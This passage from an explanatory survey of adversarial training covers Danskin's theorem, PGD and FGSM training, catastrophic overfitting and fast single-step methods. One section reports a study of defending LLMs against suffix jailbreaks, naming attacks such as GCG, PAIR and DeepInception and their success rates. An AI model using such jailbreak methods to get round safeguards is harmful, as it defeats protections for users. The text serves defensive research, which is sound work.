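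$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The trainer can then find δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. This works because the worst-case loss φ is never below the loss at δ*, and the two are equal at the current parameters. Two smooth surfaces that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so the gradient computed with δ* fixed is also the gradient of φ.

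The theorem doesn't need g to be convex in θ or concave in δ, but real networks break its conditions in other ways. Most contain ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This creates kinks where the loss has no derivative. Mądry and colleagues disregard these points because they have zero volume, so training should almost never land on one.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD finds local peaks, while the theorem concerns the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local peak is the highest point of some smaller region S′ around it, so training with the gradient there lowers the worst loss in S′. This helps against the adversarial example PGD found, but may not affect a higher peak elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply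 to an inexact maximiser, and relies instead on experience that the training does produce robustness, at least to the kind of perturbation it used.

A short calculation shows how much inexactness the gradient can tolerate. Suppose there is a single worst perturbation, the attack stops at a distance r from it, and the parameter gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. The computed gradient ĝ is then off by at most Kr, and

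$$\hat g^\top \nabla\varphi \;\ge\; \lVert\nabla\varphi\rVert\,\big(\lVert\nabla\varphi\rVert - Kr\big).$$

As long as Kr is smaller than the length of the true gradient, a small enough step against ĝ still lowers the worst-case loss. In the linear example, the one-feature attack gives a gradient less than five degrees away from the exact gradient.

But r measures the distance between perturbations, not the difference between their losses. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached had very similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the ball. So PGD may come close to the highest loss while staying far from the perturbation that produces it, in which case the inequality gives no guarantee.

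### When several perturbations tie

Danskin's formula takes a maximum over every worst perturbation, and Mądry and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from it. They claimed as a corollary that reversing the gradient at any one of these perturbations, if it isn't zero, gives a *descent direction*, in which a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved this false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*.

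Their co-author Volkan Cevher teaches a one-line counterexample. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, takes the function

$$f(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in[-1,1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At θ = 0 every δ gives the same value, so every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a descent step moves θ below zero and increases |θ|. The corollary's proof establishes that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. The mistake is to conclude from this that the loss must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a differentiable function, but when several δ tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions.

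In this example θ = 0 is already the best possible parameter, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, training can miss a helpful step when perturbations tie for the worst loss. Suppose perturbations A and B tie, with parameter gradients (2, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. To first order, a step of size t against A's gradient lowers the loss on A by 5t but raises the loss on B by t, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the step is. A step of t along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses by t, but an attack that returns only A does not reveal this.

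Exact ties may be rare, and if one perturbation has even a slightly higher loss than all the others, Danskin's single-maximiser case applies. Cevher's slides for a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, plot the perturbations that an attack finds from different starting points. These stay clearly apart and have similar losses. He concludes that the optimised perturbation is typically not unique, but similar losses are not exact ties. Near-ties still matter, because real training steps have a fixed size and can lower the highest loss while raising a nearly equal one above it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also describes this danger, in which a model becomes less sensitive to one adversarial example and more sensitive to others for the same input.

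Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several maximisers for each input and computes a direction from all of them. On CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values), DDi was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on. In networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher says in the lecture that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

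Repetition may be part of the explanation, because if one update raises the loss on B, the next attack on that image is likely to find B. In the two-parameter example, a step against A's gradient followed by one against B's lowers the loss on A by 4t and the loss on B by t. Whatever the reason, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial training examples fall steadily throughout training. This is evidence that the whole procedure works, even though the objection removes a proof that each update helps.

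### The cost of a stronger training attack

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data. The attacks in such a run need 60 million gradient computations with 10-step PGD, and would need 3 billion with PGD-50-10. Testing the finished model on every test image with PGD-50-10 needs at most 5 million. An evaluator can therefore use fifty times as many gradient computations on each image as the trainer does per epoch, and still need at most a twelfth of the total.

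Extra computation spent on an attack also helps less in training than in evaluation. Every update changes the model, so a perturbation that took a lot of computation to find is out of date by the next epoch, while an evaluation attack targets a fixed model. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Over 120 epochs, each image gets 120 starts, spread over successive versions of the model. With language models, where one attack can take thousands of forward passes, some trainers reduce computation further by reusing stored attacks.

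Using more computation for the training attack often improves robustness very little. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40, with a step size of ε/6, the final robustness hardly changed. Cevher's lecture compares ordinary 10-step PGD training with training on a more computationally demanding attack, which runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result. Against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the two models scored 44.4% and 44.3% at their best points in training. The more demanding attack did prevent a later decline. By the end of training, the PGD model had fallen to 42.6%, while the other still scored 44.1%.

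### Weaker attacks early in training

Around 2019 and 2020, several groups reported that a weaker training attack could even do better than a strong one. To study this, Wang and colleagues needed a measure of how well an attack had solved the inner problem. Their First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) for an altered input x′ is

$$c(x') = \varepsilon\lVert\nabla\rVert_1 - (x'-x)^\top\nabla,$$

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at x′. It gives the further rise in loss that would be possible inside the ball if the loss were linear around x′. In the linear example above, FOSC is zero for the FGSM input and 0.045 for the input with one changed feature. A value of zero doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst case, since any local peak also scores zero.

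Wang and colleagues found that good solutions to the inner problem mattered mainly towards the end of training. PGD easily found inputs with low FOSC in the early epochs but had more difficulty later, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong examples early on. When they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust. They then designed a schedule in which PGD stops perturbing an image once its FOSC drops below a threshold. The threshold starts at a level typical of FGSM examples and falls linearly to zero shortly before training ends.

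*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which uses the model's answer to decide when to stop the attack. After each PGD step, the program checks whether the model mislabels the image. If it does, the attack ends at once or after τ more steps, where τ is a small number the trainer sets. If the model never mislabels the image, PGD runs to its usual limit. Formally, the method looks for the image with the *lowest* loss among the allowed images that the model gets wrong by at least a small margin.

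Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD pushes images too far. After the model misclassifies an altered cat as a dog, the attack continues until the image's representation in the network's inner layers is mixed in with those of real dogs, and the network must then learn to separate them. Friendly examples, which come from stopping the attack earlier, lie just across the decision boundary and are easier to fit. The attack also gets stronger during training without a schedule, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. The method saves computation because most attacks end early.

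The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Zhang and colleagues collected for networks of the same type. C&W is a gradient attack designed to raise a wrong class's score above the correct class's.

| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Friendly training, ε = 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
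| Friendly training, ε = 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

The schedule gained 2.9 points against PGD but only half a point against C&W, and lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Friendly training at the usual radius was about as robust as standard training and 2 points more accurate on unaltered images. The largest gain came from friendly training at twice the radius, where the attack stopped sooner but was allowed to change the images more. Standard training largely failed on CIFAR-10 at radii above 0.06, or about 15/255. In a separate experiment, raising τ above 2 reduced accuracy on unaltered images without making the network more robust.

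When Zhang and colleagues applied early stopping to TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on unaltered and altered images, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. These comparisons are good evidence that a weaker training attack need not reduce robustness. The evidence that it increases robustness is weaker, because the tests used gradient attacks of at most 100 steps and all the scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

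### A two-step attack for training and AutoAttack for testing

A weak attack can be enough for training, so researchers can use the saved computation for other parts of training, provided they test the resulting model properly. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) did this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, using only two steps of APGD per training image at ε = 4/255.

Singh and colleagues tested their models on 5,000 validation images with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD that maximise different losses, and a third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the others to fail. Where a full run would have taken too much computation, they used a single attack of 40 steps with 3 restarts and noted that its scores differed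 from AutoAttack's by roughly 1 to 2 points.

Changes to the rest of the training recipe made a large difference. The figures below are for a small modern image network with a modified first stage, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training recipe | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% |
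| Start from a network already trained on unaltered images | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Heavier random alteration of the training images | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 12 points without a stronger training attack. For large networks it reached 56.3%, 2.8 points above the previous best. These results don't settle whether a ten-step attack would have trained an even better model. But the robustness claim doesn't depend on the two-step attack used in training, because the evidence for it comes from AutoAttack, which searched the same ball by several methods and whose scores mean the same thing however the model was trained.

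### Short suffixes against longer ones

A training attack can also save effort by searching a smaller space. In a suffix jailbreak, for example, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens and about 10^540 of 120 tokens. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that training on suffixes of length of order √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length of order M.

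The theorem concerns a much simpler model than an LLM, a single-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N solved regression problems, each a list of d numbers x with the answer $w^\top x$, followed by a new x whose answer the model must predict. The weights w vary from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The attacker appends M more solved examples, which play the role of the tokens in a suffix, and may shift the x in each by a Euclidean distance of at most ε.

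The proof assumes that:

- training runs for unlimited time, by continuous gradient descent, from small starting parameters of a particular form;
- training minimises an upper bound on the min-max loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse;
- the suffix lengths in training and testing grow no faster than N;
- ε is of order √d, and the spread of the data stays bounded.

The model's squared error under attack is then at most of order

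$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, through the ratio √M_test / M_train. If the attacker's suffix grows from 100 examples to 400, doubling the training suffix keeps the term the same.

The bound is larger for a short training suffix than for a long one. Its last term is N² when M_train = √M_test, but a far smaller N²/M² when both suffixes have length M. The theorem guarantees only that the bound stops growing with the length of the attacker's suffix if the training suffix grows at least as fast as the square root of that length. The actual error could behave differently, since this is an upper bound.

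Fu and colleagues trained five open LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% for suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For Vicuna-7B, that training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

When GCG was also the evaluation attack, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show that the square root is the right form, since any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with the success rate too.

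The pattern was less consistent for attacks that the models weren't trained against. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant in only some of the models, and for GCQ on Llama-3-8B it was zero. Two more, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation in their success rates to correlate.

Training with longer suffixes eventually stops helping against attacks that don't use suffixes. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, succeeded against the original Vicuna-7B 84% of the time. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered this to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes lowered it only to 55%. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction, fell from 76% to zero with 20-token suffixes.

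## When the model learns to resist only the training attack

A weak training attack is good enough as long as its examples keep pushing the model towards robustness. Single-step attacks can stop doing this partway through training. With an attack $f$ in place of the true maximum, the program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, f(\theta,x,y), y)\big].$$

The parameters θ appear twice in the training loss, because the attack computes its perturbation from the model's gradients. The loss can therefore fall because fewer adversarial examples remain, or because the gradients now lead the attack to harmless inputs. The trainer holds each perturbation fixed while updating the parameters, so the updates are not directly optimised to weaken the attack, but the loss does not penalise updates that weaken it.

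### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images. When FGSM changed each colour value by 8 levels, the classifier was right on 88.7% of the altered images but only 76.6% of the original photographs.

They named this effect *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues then tried a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class the model considers least likely, which doesn't require the correct label. Accuracy was now lower on altered images than on the originals, at 73.4% against 77.3%. Multi-step attacks didn't leak labels either, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict.

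However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that did not use the correct labels. Its alternative explanation is that after single-step training, a full step along the gradient's signs can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Avoiding label leaking did not make the classifier robust. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the least-likely-class attack kept about 74% accuracy against that attack at 8 levels. When the attack took many small steps, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinarily trained network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites work that attributes the apparent robustness of such networks mainly to *gradient masking*, where gradients no longer lead an attack to inputs that would fool the network. These networks are degenerate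 solutions of the min-max problem, with a low training loss but almost no robustness.

### A sudden collapse

FGSM training often produces some robustness before it fails. *Catastrophic overfitting* is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training, while the model still resists the single-step attack used to train it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one case on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For over 20 epochs, FGSM was a good enough attack, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

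*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes *robust overfitting* as a gradual decline in accuracy on attacked test images while accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Robust overfitting, which also occurs in PGD training, is a different problem because the model fails on new images rather than on new attacks.

### An error halfway to the boundary

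A small example shows how a model can resist FGSM and still be easy to fool. Suppose an attacker moves an image along the FGSM direction, and let t be the distance travelled, from 0 at the original to 1 at the boundary of the ball. Suppose also that the model's margin, which is negative when the answer is wrong, is

$$m(t) = 0.3 - 2.1t + 2.2t^2.$$

| Position | Margin | Loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)) |
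|---|---|---|
| Original image, t = 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| A quarter of the way, t = 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| Halfway, t = 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Boundary, t = 1 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

At the original image, the margin falls at a rate of 2.1, so FGSM's linear approximation predicts a margin of −1.8 at the boundary. The actual margin there is 0.4, so the model classifies the FGSM image correctly and with a lower loss than the original, although it is wrong everywhere from t = 0.17 to t = 0.78. PGD with a step size of 0.25 produces an error on its first step and reaches t = 0.5 on its second, then reverses direction because the gradient has changed sign.

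Training on the FGSM image increases the margin at the boundary, where it is already positive, but does not directly correct the error halfway between the clean image and the FGSM image. An attack with half the step size would have found that misclassified image, and the model would have been trained on it.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this resistance to only some perturbation sizes *epsilon overfitting*. Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that training at a single ε produced robustness only at that ε, and recommended drawing a random ε for each image.

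### Random starts

Wong and colleagues proposed a simple repair in which the training attack starts from a random point in the ball, takes one step of size α, and clips the result back to the ball. They tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-50-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Starting point for the training attack | Step size α | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.4% |
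| Random point | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.0% |

Their explanation was that random starts make the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM normally changes every colour value by exactly ε, so it trains the model only at the corners of the ball, while random starts also produce points inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving each finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only at corners is enough if the corners are well chosen.

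They argue that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The average squared change per colour value is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}.$$

For α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, the square root of this is about 7/255. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so FGSM is more reliable over the shorter distance. At α = 16/255, the step size at which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed, the formula gives exactly 8/255, the same as plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the randomness and reduced the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% from random starts and well above the 36.4% from full-size steps.

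A random start often only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it pushed the collapse back from epoch 20 to epoch 70. It also fails at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and random starts extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a model with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the model collapsed. The model collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas random-start training without PGD overfitted after about 15,000 batches. The paper concluded that FGSM training succeeds when the model can recover, with or without random starts.

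### GradAlign

If FGSM fails because the loss bends inside the ball, the trainer can penalise the bending. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it with *gradient alignment*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where η is a random point in the ball. The value is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball and close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. It fell dramatically when their FGSM-trained network collapsed. Their method GradAlign adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss. In their tests it prevented the collapse at radii where random starts had failed, and the resulting robustness was close to that of ten-step PGD training.

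GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains gradients, which the program must differentiate again. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) timed over twenty methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, training took 1,902 seconds with random-start FGSM, 5,612 with GradAlign and 6,954 with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, GradAlign took longer than PGD.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, halved GradAlign's training time and got better results by aligning the model's outputs instead of its gradients. They also found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the random noise added to the images.

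GradAlign also doesn't always prevent the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it three times on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and training collapsed every time. Its earlier success at large radii may have depended on other training settings.

### A collapse within 100 batches

Most studies record robustness once per epoch, too rarely to show how a collapse develops. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which measures how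 well they agree, fell from 0.82 to zero.

More frequent measurements revealed a short warning period, in which the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Images also failed in a fairly consistent order, starting with those the healthy model had classified by the smallest margins.

Pan then asked whether the training loss could have pushed the weights back. At each of 12 points before and after the collapse, Pan took the current weights $w$ and a running average of past weights $\bar w$, and moved between them in a straight line:

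$$w(a) = \bar w + a(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

Along every path, the loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. But on the paths after the collapse, the model lost between 69% and 77% of its robustness under PGD-10. Because the training loss is nearly flat, it has almost no gradient along the path, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region without reaching a better minimum of the training loss.

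The loss may look flat partly because Pan trained the network with label smoothing, which replaces each label with a less certain one and keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier. A change of a few per cent in such a loss can correspond to a larger change in accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that escaping the training attack also lowers the loss, but it does show that a trainer who watches only the loss could easily miss the collapse.

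A slightly stronger attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although PGD-10 fooled the model on most of the images. Pan suggests that gradients nearly vanish where the model is very confident, so short attacks stall while longer ones succeed.

### Resetting the weights to their average

The running average stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. After each batch, the program updates it as

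$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w.$$

After 100 batches, 95% of the weight average still comes from weights that predate those batches, so a sudden collapse barely affects it at first. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark in which the model collapsed, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training in the other seven.

Pan uses the average to repair the model. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their average. Accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, while in collapsing runs it dipped by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch. Raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset in one run by an epoch. By then the average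 had already deteriorated, and the run finished with 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% when it used the 8-point threshold.

The reset does not work for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and altered images. The table compares AutoAttack results at ε = 8/255 with results from Pan and Yao's benchmark. NuAT also penalises output differences, and LIET removes label information during training.

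| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10. Pan's method matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. It took about half as long as PGD training on the CIFAR datasets.

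These scores are better evidence about the underlying method than about the reset. In the runs used for the table, the program never reset the weights on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and did so in only one of four runs on CIFAR-10. With the reset disabled, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. One of these used a random seed that had survived without a reset even when the reset was available, so chance explains part of the difference. The run that Pan repeated with different thresholds is better evidence for the reset. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

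### Hidden triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the collapsed model processes these patterns through a separate pathway from ordinary image features. This resembles label leaking, where the perturbation also helps the model find the correct answer.

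To test the idea, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, random-start training normally ended with zero accuracy under 50-step PGD, but with the extra term it ended with 21%. This is indirect evidence, because the term could also stabilise training in some other way. They also found that the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in the collapsed model, which is hard to reconcile with strong triggers. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class patterns make up only a small part of each perturbation.

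The comparison did lead to useful repairs. One epoch of training on unaltered images, a common way to remove backdoors, could restore a collapsed model, but the collapse tended to return. Collapsed models also had some weights far from the average for their layer, and penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable at ε = 16/255.

The same penalty worked against deliberately planted patterns. Zhao and colleagues added a pattern for each class to the training images, and an ordinary network relied on the patterns so heavily that it classified only 10% of clean images correctly. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 86% for patterns of up to 6/255, but only to 47% at 8/255. This supports some overlap between the two problems, though the penalty evidently doesn't remove every kind of trigger.

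### Adjusting the step size

Teymourian and colleagues locate the problem in the fixed step size. Their method SORA compares the gradient $g$ at the starting point with the gradient $g'$ at the altered image. Training computes both anyway, so the comparison adds almost no cost. With $p$ for the signs of $g$, the step size is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^\top g'/\lVert g\rVert_1}\right)$$

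as long as the fraction $p^\top g'/\lVert g\rVert_1$ is below 1, and α_max otherwise. The fraction is close to 1 if the loss keeps rising at the same rate, which gives a large step. It turns negative if the loss has started to fall, which gives a small one.

In the toy case, the margin's slope changes from −2.1 at the original to +2.3 at the boundary, a ratio of about −1.1. If α₀ is the full step of 1, the formula gives 1/2.1, or about 0.48, almost exactly where the margin is lowest. In practice, SORA sets α₀ to a small constant, averages the fraction over earlier batches, and draws a separate random step between 0 and α* for each colour value.

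The angle between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to change around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

SORA's advantage is clearest on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical tissue images. It reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, while two established single-step methods, N-FGSM and AAER, each reached 1.9%. When Teymourian and colleagues replaced the adaptive step size with a fixed one, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest permitted step, so experiments there would have shown little about why adapting the step matters.

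In all three accounts, a single gradient step no longer reaches the collapsed model's errors, but each account explains a different part of the failure. Pan's describes how the weights leave the robust region, the backdoor account describes what the model may learn instead, and SORA's explains why a fixed step doesn't correct the failure. None of the experiments tests the three explanations against one another.

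### Is the problem solved?

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, there is a good case for single-step training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, several single-step methods came within a percentage point of averaged PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack. They took less than half the time to train, and their results varied little over three runs.

Methods that work on one dataset often don't work on another. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and among the worst on the other two datasets. N-FGSM and AAER avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 but had almost no robustness on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for competing methods. For some, they found none that worked well on PathMNIST, and for others, they found settings that worked there but did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. A few methods stayed robust on PathMNIST but needed substantially more computation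 or memory.

Weak tests also miss some of the remaining failures. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Pan and Yao, averaged over three runs. SSAT is another single-step method, and ELLE penalises departures from local linearity.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without weight averaging | 48.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| SSAT | 52.4% | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| ELLE | 50.7% | 47.2% | 32.5% |

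Both single-step methods look more robust than PGD training when tested with PGD-10, but are clearly less robust under AutoAttack. ELLE's AutoAttack scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its PGD-10 scores had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so they gave little sign of a problem.

At larger radii, even runs without a collapse can score much higher under a short attack than under a stronger one. Random-start training with Zhao and colleagues' outlier penalty at ε = 16/255 finished with 36% accuracy under PGD-10 but 16% under AutoAttack.

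A weak validation attack can also lead to keeping the wrong checkpoint, because checkpoints that merely mask their gradients may score higher than robust ones. Pan's collapsed network scored 86% under three-step PGD, so selecting by that score would have favoured it over every robust checkpoint. Selecting with PGD-10 is safer but can fail in the same way. In one of Pan's runs, the checkpoint selected with PGD-10 had 43% validation accuracy but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. In another, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59%, while accuracy on the test images under AutoAttack was 7.6%. Pan attributes the second case to memorised validation data. But PGD-10 is also much weaker than AutoAttack, so a stronger attack on the same validation images might have exposed the failure.

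Running a strong attack after every epoch would defeat the purpose of fast training. PGD-50-10 on 1,000 validation images takes up to 500,000 gradient computations, while an epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes about 98,000. PGD-10 on the same validation images takes only 10,000, so a trainer could run it after each epoch to catch most collapses early, then run PGD-50-10 on five candidate checkpoints at the end. For a 100-epoch run, this final check would add about a quarter to the training computation, and the trainer would no longer be choosing a model based on an attack it may have learned to evade during training.

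## Training on examples outside the threat model

Random-start FGSM clips every training image back into the ε-ball, so training for ε = 8/255 never includes a larger change than those the network must resist. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduces N-FGSM, which omits this clipping. Almost all of its training images fall outside the threat model, yet the resulting networks resist attacks within it.

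### N-FGSM step by step

The N stands for noise. For each training image $x$, the program does the following.

1. Draw a random number between −2ε and 2ε for each colour value and add it to that value.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on the noisy image to get the gradient.
3. Move every value by a further ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Update the parameters on the result, using the original label and without clipping the image back to the ball around $x$.

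In symbols, with η for the noise,

$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon].$$

At ε = 8/255, the noise moves a colour value by up to 16 levels and the gradient step moves it by another 8. The largest change is 24/255, three times what the threat model allows. A value stays within the permitted 8 levels only if the noise and the gradient step point in opposite directions, which happens about half the time. The chance of this happening for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is roughly one in 2^3072, so practically every training image lies outside the ball.

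The tests, by contrast, allow changes of at most 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from de Jorge and colleagues, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Largest change in training | Unaltered images | PGD-50-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 8/255 | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| GradAlign | 8/255 | 81.9% | 48.1% |
| N-FGSM | 24/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
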